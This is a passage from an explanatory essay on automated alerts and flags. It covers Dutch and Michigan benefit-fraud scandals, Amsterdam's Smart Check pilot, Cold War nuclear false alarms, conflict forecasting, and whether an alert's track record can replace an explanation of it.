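A rough calculation suggests that the model accounted for a minority of the harm. At 100 applications a month, it would have selected about 7,200 between 2013 and 2018, while 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims by June 2021. The division may have reviewed more than 100 a month, and some of those who came forward may not have been wronged. But Amnesty also calls the model a small but important part of the scandal.

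The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The government had promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused, and by June it had paid 19,000 of them. Amnesty warned that some would wait years, and objected that the fixed sum offered no redress for discrimination.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let its computer system make fraud findings, whereas in the Netherlands an official at least had to open the file. Government Technology reports that the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, on cases dating back as far as 2007. Northern Express describes the case of Theresa Martin, who had claimed benefits in 2013 when she could not get enough work. She was innocent, but she received a bill for almost $9,000, and the agency sought penalties through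 its system without any legal finding of guilt.

Many of the errors arose because the agency averaged wages over a whole quarter. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but people claim unemployment benefits by the week. Suppose a woman earns $7,800 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining seven. Averaged over 13 weeks, her wages come to $600 a week, so she appears to have been earning while she claimed. Her employer could clear this up with a phone call, and so could she if the notice showed her the calculation.

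The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency blamed averaged wages for 72% of the fraud findings it had reversed so far in a review of cases with some staff involvement (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). The State of Michigan later said that in most of the reversed cases people had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless many people had been overpaid a little and averaging made the overpayments look large.

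The later statement also shows that a MiDAS fraud finding combined two claims. One was that the state had overpaid someone, which wage records could confirm or refute. The other was that the person had lied, but wage records, like OpenAI's flagged conversations, could not establish intent. The Dutch authorities also went from a score for a possibly incorrect application to a label of fraud.

### What the 93% error rate covers

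Michigan later re-examined the findings in stages. The best-known result, a 93% error rate, comes from the first stage. *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), from the union newspaper Michigan Building Trades, gives exact counts for that stage. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) gives the overall result. The groups in this table overlap.

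| Findings re-examined | Number | Reversed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by the computer alone, first review | 22,427 | 20,965 (93%) | Michigan Building Trades |
| Some staff involvement, interim count in May 2017 | 14,454 | 6,872 (47.5%) | Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency |
| Started by the computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | State of Michigan |
| All fraud penalties that people had not appealed | Over 62,000 | About 44,000 (70%) | WKAR |

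Ford School (2024), an explainer from the University of Michigan, gives 93% as the error rate of the whole system. But Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases and the state had re-examined only some of them. The error rate for all the cases that people had not appealed was lower but still very high, at 70%. None of these reviews looked for fraud that MiDAS had missed, so they don't measure its sensitivity.

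The final review covered 62,784 cases. If the 44,000 reversals include 44% of the cases that went to an investigator, then about 34,000 of the 40,195 that did not, or 85%, were wrong. Investigators therefore seem to have helped, although they may have received clearer cases. Some may have missed errors because of automation bias, but an investigator who simply repeated the calculation with the same quarterly wages would have got the same wrong answer.

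The agency said it stopped issuing automatic findings in August 2015. Michigan Public (2016) reported the following May that many people involved doubted whether anyone was really reviewing the flags. John Philo, of the Sugar Law Center, said the state was still deciding fraud cases automatically.

By August 2017 the state was refunding $20.8 million, or less than $500 per reversed case. That is far below a bill like Martin's, perhaps because the state had not yet collected what it claimed from many people. A lawsuit over the false findings led to a separate $20 million settlement. Ford School says the settlement gives the plaintiffs more than the agency had wrongly claimed they owed, after a wait of nearly nine years. The explainer puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000.

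### Why the errors lasted

An accused person often has the evidence that would correct a mistake, such as a payslip or a signed contract, and a strong reason to produce it. A right to contest flags therefore also helps an agency find its own errors, but only if people know what to contest.

When Dutch parents asked which information was wrong or which document was missing, they often got no answer, and Amnesty International says that the tax authority consistently refused to clarify its decisions. European law gives people some rights to an explanation of automated decisions, but these parents needed the official's reason for stopping or reclaiming the money, which is more basic than an explanation of the model. If a signature was missing, the official could have told them so in one sentence without knowing anything about the risk score.

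Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) summarises two reports by the state auditor. One found that in 2014 Michigan's unemployment agency had failed to give people accused of fraud adequate notice, so they could not appeal in time. The other found that the fraud finding was upheld in only 8% of appeals.

If nobody appealed, the finding stood, and in practice the agency treated silence as confirmation. Its own later review found that 70% of the findings nobody had appealed were wrong, so a person's failure to appeal was very poor evidence of fraud. People usually assume that those who appeal have the strongest cases, and the gap between this 70% and the 92% for appealed findings suggests that they did.

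Counting unappealed findings as correct also hides errors from managers. Suppose an agency issues 1,000 fraud findings and 700 are wrong. Only 50 people appeal, and 46 of them win. If the agency counts every other finding as correct, it will calculate an error rate of 4.6%. Worse notices lead to fewer appeals, which makes the agency appear to be doing better. The share of appeals that succeed is a more useful figure. When 46 out of 50 succeed, managers should stop issuing findings and examine a random sample of the cases that nobody appealed.

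Deadlines made errors even harder to correct. The governor's office said state law prevented it from reviewing cases more than a year old. According to Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, the US Department of Labor said this was untrue where the state had not followed federal rules. A time limit on appeals makes sense when people have received a clear notice, but otherwise it mainly prevents the agency's mistakes from being corrected.

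The Dutch model could also have learned from uncorrected mistakes. The division kept adding examples of correct and incorrect applications to the training data. If an official wrongly rejected an application and the parents could not get the decision overturned, the case could be added as an incorrect application, and the model would then give higher scores to similar families. How often this happened is unknown, but a working appeals process would have improved the model and protected the parents.

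In both places, people faced consequences before anyone had verified the fraud flag, even though there was time to check first. A benefits office loses little by waiting a week for a contract, whereas a family that misses a childcare payment may lose the childcare place and then the job that depended on it. These families also have less money and time to fight the decision. A demand to repay years of benefits at once is also hard to reverse after a family has lost its home.

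The agencies had a financial reason to act on the flags anyway. The Dutch tax authority had to recover enough from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of detecting them. According to the Ford School, raising revenue was one of the aims of MiDAS. If an agency keeps the money it collects by mistake and ignores the harm to the family, a false alarm seems to cost it nothing or even make it money. Under the rule for acting on alerts, it should then act on every flag, however unreliable.

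The Dutch tax authority gave wrong answers to outsiders who tried to investigate its system. In July 2017 it told Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of its benefits division acknowledged that earlier statements had been incorrect or incomplete. By then, an employee had deleted the results of searches by nationality, citing privacy rules, and there were no training records for the model from before March 2016. The minister later told the Tweede Kamer that nobody could establish how much nationality had helped to detect fraud, because staff had never recorded this.

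### Amsterdam's attempt at a fairer model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these faults with Smart Check, a model that helped staff decide which welfare applications needed further investigation. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the model used 15 data points about applicants' housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. It labelled each application as worth investigating or not, and showed which data had led to the label.

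The Digital Speaker's blog post *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* identifies the model as an explainable boosting machine. This type of model calculates a separate contribution for each input, and sometimes for a pair of inputs, then adds them up. Staff can therefore see exactly how much an applicant's income or housing situation affected the total.

The city also left decisions on flagged applications to its staff. One employee checked whether a flagged application really needed investigation, a second investigated it and a third decided whether to grant the benefit. Staff received training and instructions on not trusting the model too much, and they could also refer unflagged applications for investigation. Unlike the Dutch parents and the people whom MiDAS accused, applicants did not face a demand for repayment just because a computer had flagged them.

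From April to July 2023, the city tested the Smart Check model on real applications to see whether it chose cases for investigation better than staff did, subjected fewer people to needless investigations and treated different groups more equally. In the city's own analysis before the test, the revised model appeared to treat groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics, including age, nationality and country of birth.

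The pilot did not confirm this. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025) is an investigation of the project by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*. The city gave the journalists several versions of the model and data on how it had evaluated real applicants. According to a copy of the article published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the city found that the system was still neither fair nor effective. The fund's project summary says that the city had already revised the model after tests showed bias, but some biases, including one against women, remained in the pilot. The city then abandoned the pilot.

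According to The Digital Speaker, the first version wrongly flagged migrants and men more often, but the bias shifted to Dutch nationals and women after the developers reweighted the training data to make some past cases count more than others. The blog is a weak source for this, although the fund's summary confirms the bias against women. The shift is plausible because reweighting corrects imbalances in past data, and future applicants may differ from the people in that data.

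Explanations of individual flags would not have revealed the bias. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men submit valid applications, and the model flags 90 of the women and 60 of the men. Each flagged woman could receive an accurate list of the inputs that raised her score, such as her savings and housing situation. The list would help her correct a wrong figure, but neither she nor the caseworker could tell from it that the model wrongly flagged women 50% more often than men. Someone had to count the flags across many applications and find out which were justified to detect the bias.

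Smart Check was trained on past applications that had required further investigation, and those records partly reflect what caseworkers had found suspicious. Explaining a flag could not correct for this weakness, which Epic's first sepsis model also had.

In 2021, Amnesty urged the Dutch government to stop using black boxes to detect welfare fraud. That recommendation would not have ruled out Smart Check. Amnesty International (2026) has since assessed risk profiling as a whole against human rights law, covering systems in the Netherlands, Denmark and France. It offers lawyers and judges arguments for contesting profiling whether or not anyone can explain the score.

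Bias remained in Amsterdam's welfare investigations after the city abandoned Smart Check. Caseworkers had always chosen which applications to investigate, and the city's analysis before the pilot suggested that they treated most groups less equally than the model did. Caseworkers can also give a reason for each choice, but the only way to find out whether their choices are fair is to compare them across groups, as the city did with the model's.

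## Missile-attack warnings and conflict forecasts

Officers who receive a missile warning have only minutes to check it. During the Cold War, a Soviet land-based missile would have taken about half an hour to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast could have arrived much sooner. The Pentagon phoned William Odom, a White House military assistant, at four in the morning on 3 October 1979 to report a submarine missile off Oregon. The call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). A radar had actually detected a rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit.

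Officers had to sort through such detections every day. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted the conference calls that command posts held to assess them. Between January 1979 and June 1980 there were 3,703 routine calls, about seven a day, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four alerts went to a threat assessment conference, which included more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. None reached the final level of conference, which would have included the president.

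Two of the four began with real events, the fall of the rocket body and a Soviet training launch. The other two, in November 1979 and June 1980, began when computers and communications equipment displayed missiles that no sensor had detected.

### November 1979: a test attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado showed a mass Soviet attack. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles shown at 1,400. The same picture appeared at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers, and at the Pentagon.

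Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a declassified White House file, contains Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report on the incident to President Jimmy Carter. NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the attack was false, but within about a minute officers began to notice discrepancies. The warning satellites were working normally but had registered no launches, and the radars had detected none of the 200 or more submarine missiles shown on the screen. Brown wrote that officers judged the warning false in under six minutes. An Air Force history note, *November 9, 1979*, gives the time as eight minutes.

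Either figure is most of the time the president would have had to order retaliation. Robert Gates, who later became CIA director, put that time at three to seven minutes in a memoir quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Before the alarm ended, ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane had taken off, the latter without the president. Brown said that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert.

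Officials soon learned that the missiles on the live display were a simulated attack from a computer test. The test software had "inexplicably transferred" to the live screens, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure. Press reports said someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion.

The officers therefore correctly dismissed the alert within minutes, although engineers never fully explained it. The Pentagon could also prevent a repeat without knowing exactly how the error happened. It banned staff from connecting the test computer to the main system without warning everyone first, and NORAD later built a separate test centre away from its headquarters.

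### June 1980: a 46-cent chip

Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, reconstructs a 1980 false alarm from declassified documents in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at the US Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. SAC phoned NORAD, which had detected nothing. Two minutes after the first reading, SAC's duty controller ordered bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines.

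The screen cleared, and the crews shut down the engines but stayed on board. The same screen then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. A few minutes later, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, followed by 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

Hart and Goldwater found that officers at every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, for three reasons:

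- the satellites and radars had detected no missiles
- the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack
- different command posts were seeing different attacks.

None of these reasons required anyone to know what was wrong with the equipment. NORAD could not have explained the fault anyway, because it could not see what its own computers were sending to the other posts.

The alert still lasted 33 minutes. At 2:49, when everyone already believed the data were false, the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater wrote that he did this to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. Podvig rejects that explanation as far too generous. The conference triggered its own standard procedures, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even though NORAD had already assessed the information as false.

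To find the fault, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration again. On the afternoon of 6 June the false warning recurred, and SAC crews started their engines a second time. Engineers then traced the error to a chip in the equipment that sent messages to the command posts. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip had replaced some zeros with 2s at random.

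That explanation is incomplete. Brown told Carter that NORAD could not get the suspected chip to fail again in tests. Random 2s also do not account for the six missiles shown on a Pentagon screen on 6 June, or the 9,000 shown for a few seconds at the alternate command post in Maryland on 28 May. In 1985, the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, blamed a 46-cent chip and lax test procedures for the false warnings, and put the cost of the fixes at over $16 million. Its earlier report, *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, had criticised poor management and inadequate computers.

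NORAD changed the test messages so that they no longer resembled an attack, and installed a screen showing what it was sending out. SAC had ordered its duty officer to alert the crews at any sign of an attack, but now required him, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' data first.

Hart and Goldwater considered the engine starts prudent, because bombers on the ground have only minutes to escape and the crews could shut the engines down again. The second engine start, on 6 June, was harder to justify, because NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault. SAC also kept its alert going for 13 minutes after the other command posts had ended their conference.

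A reversible step can also look threatening to another country. After the June alarms, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see the American preparations on their warning screens and respond in kind. A US defence official could only say he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

### September 1983: Stanislav Petrov

On the night of 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported a missile launch from the United States, then several more. The total is usually given as five missiles, and *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) takes that figure from a 1999 *Washington Post* report. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellites' command centre, told his superiors that the alarm was false.

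Historians cannot time Petrov's decision as precisely as those in the American cases. Almost no documents on Soviet accidents are available, so they rely on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories (Podvig, 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*). Real missiles would have taken roughly half an hour to arrive. Soviet ground radars would have detected them minutes after the satellites did, but Physics Today reports that the radars showed nothing unusual.

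Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction. They also looked at the picture from the satellite's sensors, which did not confirm a launch. The picture came from the same satellites as the alarm, but it had not passed through the algorithm that raised the alarm.

Petrov's reasons for his judgement are known from his own account, much of which he gave to the journalist David Hoffman. He said that an American attack without warning was unlikely even in a tense year, that a real one would involve far more missiles, and that the system was new and known to raise false alarms. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) adds that he spent most of his working time refining the system's software, which had entered service before it was fully ready. An officer without that experience might have taken the clean equipment check as proof of an attack.

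The number of missiles was weaker evidence than the picture, because interpreting it depended on what Petrov thought the Americans would do. A few missiles could have meant an accidental launch or a strike aimed at the Soviet leadership.

A military commission reportedly found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting conditions. Podvig takes this from a 1993 article in a Russian military history journal and does not date the finding.

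Podvig thinks the common claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war exaggerates the danger, because the alarm had probably already reached the General Staff automatically and others would probably have recognised it as false. Even if they had not, the leadership would probably have done no more than issue a preliminary command, which made it technically possible to send a launch order. It would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch. This makes Petrov's report less decisive, but it was still correct and useful to his superiors.

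### Requiring two kinds of sensor

The US warning system combines sensors that work on different physical principles, a practice called dual phenomenology. Satellites detect the infrared heat of a burning rocket motor, and radars detect radio waves reflected from the missile. Something that causes a false alarm in one kind of sensor is unlikely to cause one in the other. In 1960, for example, a radar in Greenland gave a false warning of a missile attack after detecting echoes from the moon, which does not resemble a rocket motor in infrared.

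Suppose that satellites and radars each falsely report an attack ten times a year, and that each false report lasts ten minutes. A year has 52,560 ten-minute periods. If the errors are independent, the expected number of periods in which both are wrong is

52,560 × (10 ÷ 52,560)² = 100 ÷ 52,560, or about 0.002 a year.

That is about one false confirmation every 500 years. But suppose one of the ten false reports comes from a fault that affects both systems at once, such as a bad computer that handles both sets of data. The two systems will then wrongly agree about once a year, or roughly 500 times as often.

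Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree also increases the number of missed attacks. If each kind detects 95% of real attacks and they miss attacks independently, both will detect only about 90% of attacks (0.95 × 0.95).

| Rule for accepting a warning | False warnings | Real attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of sensor | 10 a year | 5% |
| Either kind | About 20 a year | 0.25% |
| Both kinds, independent errors | One in about 500 years | About 10% |
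| Both kinds, one shared false report a year | About 1 a year | About 10% |

In 1979 and 1980, satellite and radar warnings both relied on NORAD's computers and communications. NORAD combined the data from every sensor and sent its assessment to the other posts, so a fault there could have displayed an attack that both satellites and radars seemed to confirm. The satellites and some coastal radars also sent data directly to the other posts, so officers could compare NORAD's assessment with that data and see that no missiles had appeared.

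Soviet officers had the same problem in January 1978. During a demonstration for a visiting party official, a radar commander in the Far East ran the live computer in training mode without telling his superiors. A warning of a simulated attack from China reached the General Staff, and a higher command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

Waiting for confirmation also leaves less time to respond. According to the National Security Archive, satellites gave the United States 25 to 30 minutes' warning, while its main radars for detecting land-based missiles gave about 15. Waiting for the radars would therefore use up at least ten minutes. Submarine-launched missiles could also destroy many of the radars early in an attack, so a president who insisted on two kinds of sensor might never get confirmation from the second.

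The Soviet Union gave its leaders more time by planning to retaliate after an attack had landed, which required weapons and communications that could survive the attack. Podvig cites a Soviet document suggesting that planners expected only about 15% of their mobile missile launchers to survive, which they thought was enough to destroy 80 targets in the United States. A false alarm is much less dangerous if leaders can wait for explosions before responding. However, Russian doctrine since 2020 has allowed a nuclear response to reliable data on a missile launch, before any explosion.

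### Artificial intelligence in nuclear warning

Governments have mostly promised to keep people in charge of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, said that AI "should not be in the loop" or decide when to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control that decision.

These promises leave open how much AI may do earlier in the process. A president could make the final decision and still rely on a machine-learning system to distinguish a missile from a forest fire. Podvig notes that people have always made nuclear decisions using information processed by computers. He doubts that having a person in the loop is much of a safeguard, since in June 1980 officers with access to sensor data still gave weight to a screen showing random numbers. He adds that if AI software produced the assessment,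 phoning NORAD might not help, because NORAD might not know how the software had reached it.

NORAD did not understand the false display in 1980 either, but its answer was useful because its staff could look at the sensors. Officers could check an AI assessment the same way if they kept access to the original data. The danger is greater if the software combines satellite and radar data into a single score and replaces the separate displays, because officers would then have one source instead of two.

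AI errors may also be harder to spot. The June 1980 screens showed absurd data, such as missiles that had already landed, although nobody had noticed an explosion. A model trained on realistic simulated attacks could report a false attack with a plausible number of missiles on plausible paths. Such a report would resemble the test scenario of November 1979, which NORAD's staff could not at first distinguish from a real attack.

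### Forecasting new wars

Conflict forecasts give governments months to act, rather than the minutes a missile warning allows. Models estimate the chance of fighting from information such as news reports, economic data and past violence. Their overall accuracy can be misleading, because wars tend to continue from one year to the next and a model can score well without predicting new ones.

In a hypothetical world of 170 countries, 30 are at war. The following year, 27 of those wars continue, three end and three new ones begin. A forecast that every country will stay as it is would be right about 164 countries, or 96%, and would catch 27 of that year's 30 wars, a sensitivity of 90%. But it would miss all three new wars, which are the ones diplomats might have prevented.

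Suppose that a model looks only at the 140 peaceful countries. It identifies two of the three that are about to go to war and wrongly flags 14 others. Its precision is 2 ÷ 16, or 12.5%, and it is less accurate overall than the forecaster who predicted no change. But it is much more useful to a foreign ministry that can send a mediator to each flagged country. A flag would be a poor reason to move troops to a border, because the other side might do the same.

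Forecasters should therefore report results separately for countries that were at peace. Even then, so few new wars begin each year that a good track record takes a long time to build.

### Marwala's readable rules

In United Nations University's *From Black Box to Watchtower* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala argues that governments should not rely on opaque conflict forecasts, however accurate. Officials cannot challenge or audit a score whose basis they do not understand, so acting on it means deferring to the machine. Marwala calls such deference "algorithmic superstition". He thinks a forecast that war is 70% likely is more useful if it also shows the reasons, the assumptions that matter and where the evidence is weakest.

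He proposes rough set theory, which groups past cases by their observable conditions and separates groups whose cases all had the same outcome from those with mixed outcomes. He illustrates it with an invented set of 70 border disputes.

| Troops at the border | Talks broken off | Past disputes | Led to war | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 12 | 12 | War |
| Yes | No | 10 | 4 | Boundary |
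| No | Yes | 8 | 0 | No war |
| No | No | 40 | 0 | No war |

The 12 disputes in the top row form what the theory calls the lower approximation of war, because every dispute with those conditions led to war. Adding the ten mixed cases gives the upper approximation, which contains every dispute whose conditions have led to war at least once. The difference between the two is the boundary region, where the known conditions don't determine whether a dispute leads to war. Marwala considers this region the method's most important output, because analysts can use it to see where to look for more information.

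He combines rough sets with fuzzy logic, which lets a condition be partly true. For example, a dispute might belong to the category "high tension" to a degree of 0.7, which measures how well the label fits, not the probability of war.

Readable rules let analysts check the specific conditions behind a conflict forecast before the outcome is known, while an opaque score does not identify such conditions. If a rule forecasts war next year because troops are in place and talks have ended, analysts can look for the troops in satellite photographs and ask diplomats about the talks. If either condition is false, the rule no longer supports the forecast.

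Readable rules may be less accurate, however. War can depend on dozens of interacting conditions, and a short rule leaves most of them out. Adding conditions splits past disputes into smaller groups, until each rule is based on only two or three cases. Epic's second sepsis model was harder to interpret than its first but caught more cases. Conflict models may not follow the same pattern, and Marwala gives no figures comparing his method with opaque ones. Researchers could find out which is more accurate by testing both on recent years not used to build either model, counting only countries that began the year at peace.

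Clear rules can also inspire too much confidence. The invented table classifies a dispute with troops at the border and no talks as certain war, because all 12 such disputes led to war. Even if the true risk were only 78%, 12 wars in a row would occur by chance about one time in 20. Officials may also accept a rule because it matches what they already believe about how wars start. A government that knew the rule could keep talks going while it prepared to attack. Marwala warns that models trained on past patterns may be wrong about new situations, a risk that applies equally to rules drawn from past disputes.

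Marwala favours hybrids, in which a complex model finds countries at risk and a readable one explains the danger. But the readable model can explain only its own forecast. If the complex model flags a country because of a pattern in food prices and the readable one relies on troop movements, officials will get a clear explanation that is unrelated to the original flag. Agreement between the models is also weaker evidence than agreement between a satellite and a radar, because both models may have learned from the same records of past wars and share the same errors.

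## Whether a good track record can replace an explanation

Marwala rejects opaque war forecasts however accurate they are. Several philosophers who write about medicine disagree, and think a system that has been right often enough needs no explanation. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People have good reason to act on an alert when they know how often alerts of that kind are wrong and the costs favour acting.
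2. They can measure how often such alerts are wrong without knowing what triggers them.
3. They can therefore have good reason to act on an alert that nobody can explain.

The rule for acting on alerts depends on the probability that an alert is true, which a track record can supply even when no one knows what triggered the alert. Suppose 30% of past alerts of the same kind were true, and responding to a true alert prevents ten times as much harm as responding to a false one causes. Acting is then worthwhile if the probability is above 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%, and 30% is well above that.

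### The argument from medicine

*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) opposes the argument that a good track record can replace an explanation, but sets it out fairly. It cites the ethicist Alex John London, who argued in 2019 that medicine has often lacked a theory of why its treatments work, so it is unfair to demand one from software. London would put accuracy before explainability where doctors have a poor understanding of what causes a disease. A less accurate system leaves some patients undiagnosed and sends others for needless tests.

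Paracetamol has relieved pain for decades, although researchers still do not fully understand how it works (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026, *Justifiability and AI*). People trust it because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them. Medicine has also done harm by relying on plausible explanations. For a long time, surgeons removed as much tissue as they could from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would stop the disease from returning. Trials then showed that smaller operations worked as well.

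*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) develops a version of the argument called computational reliabilism. It holds that a doctor can justifiably believe an algorithm's result, such as a dose of chemotherapy, if the algorithm gives trustworthy results most of the time. This standard of reliability requires more than a good test score. Software that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces might do well on a test and still fail the standard, because experts know that facial structure does not indicate criminality. Somebody therefore has to know what kind of information the system uses, even if nobody knows why a particular case scored highly.

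Someone can be justified in believing a prediction and still not know what to do about it. Babic and colleagues describe a model that predicts when a patient will die. Even if the prediction is accurate, a doctor must still decide whether to tell the patient, and an explanation of the prediction would not answer that question.

London's argument is strongest when explainable systems are less accurate. According to Buijsman, studies have not found a consistent trade-off between explainability and accuracy. Epic's second sepsis model was more accurate than its first but harder to interpret. A hospital should still compare the available models before it accepts an opaque one.

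### What the Supreme Court accepted from a drug dog

American courts already accept alerts from police dogs, which cannot explain them. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), a police dog named Aldo alerted at the door of a truck. The officer searched the truck and found ingredients for making methamphetamine, but none of the drugs Aldo was trained to detect. Aldo alerted to the same truck at a later stop, and the officer found nothing of interest.

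Florida's supreme court had required the police to produce records of the dog's performance in the field, including its false alerts. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. It held that good results in a training or certification programme can be enough to justify a search, as long as the defendant can challenge the evidence.

The Court preferred controlled tests because the trainer knows where the drugs are and can tell whether the dog was right. In the field, if a dog ignores a car that contains drugs, the police usually do not search it and never learn of the miss. If the dog alerts and the police find nothing, it may have smelled drugs that were in the car the day before.

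However, as with a gun detector's score, a good test result does not show how often alerts are right where the danger is rarer than in the test. If a dog alerts to 95% of cars with drugs and 5% of cars without, 95% of its alerts are correct when half the cars contain drugs, but only 16% are correct when one in 100 does.

A search also checks whether the alert was right. The dog's record would not be enough to convict the driver of possessing drugs without evidence of the drugs themselves. The ruling therefore supports relying on a track record to justify a check, but gives much less support to acting on an alert that nobody can check.

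### Rare dangers leave little record

When a track record contains thousands of false alarms and hardly any real dangers, people know a good deal about how often the system's alerts are wrong, but little about how often it misses a danger.

Suppose a gun detector has caught every real gun so far. The table gives the lowest sensitivity still plausible after an unbroken run of successes, meaning a detector with that sensitivity would have a 5% chance of such a run.

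| Real guns, all detected | Lowest plausible sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

Most school districts will never have 59 real guns pass their cameras. NORAD had even fewer real cases, because its officers assessed thousands of possible threats but no missile attack ever came. Its record shows how the system produces false alarms, but not whether it would detect an attack.

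A record with no true alerts is still useful. If the first 1,000 alerts are all false, the precision is probably below 0.3%. Responding immediately would then be worthwhile only if it avoided a loss more than about 330 times the loss from a false alarm.

Defenders of the track-record argument can reply that organisations should test their systems on staged dangers. Police can send volunteers past cameras, and schools can test detectors with dummy guns. This works well if the staged danger resembles the real one, but nobody can stage a future war. Districts can also pool their records, but the pooled record may not apply to a particular site, since a detector that works in a bright corridor may fail in a dark car park.

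For the rarest dangers, people rely on knowing how the detector works. Engineers expect a satellite to detect a missile attack because its sensor responds to the infrared heat from burning rocket motors. That gives them some confidence about an event that has never happened. A neural network trained on simulated attacks justifies much less confidence, because nobody knows which features of the simulations it depends on. London's comparison with medicine is weak here, since a trial of paracetamol can include thousands of people in pain, and there have been no real attacks to test the detector on.

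### Updates can invalidate the record

A track record describes the version of the system that produced it. When that version changes, the result can be what Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, call update opacity, where even expert users cannot tell why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous version for the same case.

Users learn from experience when to trust a system, and an update can make that experience misleading. For example, a nurse might learn that a sepsis model often gives false alarms for patients recovering from surgery. If the vendor fixes the fault without telling her, she may keep discounting alerts that are now correct.

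An update can make a model wrong about cases it used to get right, even when it improves the model overall. Suppose the old version was wrong about 100 of 1,000 test cases and the new one is wrong about only 80. If the old version was right about 60 of those 80, staff will see 60 errors in cases where they have learned to trust the model.

Models need updates because they get worse as patients, cameras and methods of fraud change. But announcing every update would not work, because a doctor treating an emergency has no time to read technical notes, and users who receive too many notices will miss the important ones. Ferrario and Hatherley propose setting thresholds in advance for how much a system may change before its users must hear about it, with different information for different users.

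The European Union's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system if a change not foreseen in the original assessment affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Ferrario and Hatherley note that smaller changes, such as recalibrating the scores, may not trigger a new assessment but can still alter how people should interpret an alert.

Supporters of the track-record argument have a good answer to part of this objection. Developers can run the new version on stored cases with known outcomes and count its errors, which may take only hours and requires no explanation. They can also tell users which kinds of cases now get different results. But the stored cases must resemble current ones, and each group must contain enough cases for the error counts to be reliable.

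Evidence from live use comes more slowly. A hospital would need about 200 alerts from each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in precision from 20% to 10%. At 20 alerts a month, that takes ten months per version. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) warns that developers may replace a model within weeks or months, before anyone has finished reviewing it.

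Correcting errors creates new versions too. Buijsman describes how Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars on the motorway. People could guess the reason from the moon's shape and colour, but the causes of many errors are less obvious. Developers can often do little except retrain the model on more data, and the retrained model then needs its own track record.

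### Acting on an alert can hide whether it was right

Police who search a truck because of an alert find out whether it contained drugs, but when a doctor treats a patient early because of an alert and the patient stays well, nobody knows whether the treatment worked or the alert was false.

Suppose a hospital receives 100 alerts that patients will deteriorate, and 60 are correct. Treatment prevents the deterioration in 45 of those 60. Only 15 of the 100 patients then deteriorate, so the alerts' precision appears in the records as 15% when it was really 60%. More successful treatment would make the alerts look even less accurate, and a manager who relied on these figures might switch off a system that was saving lives.

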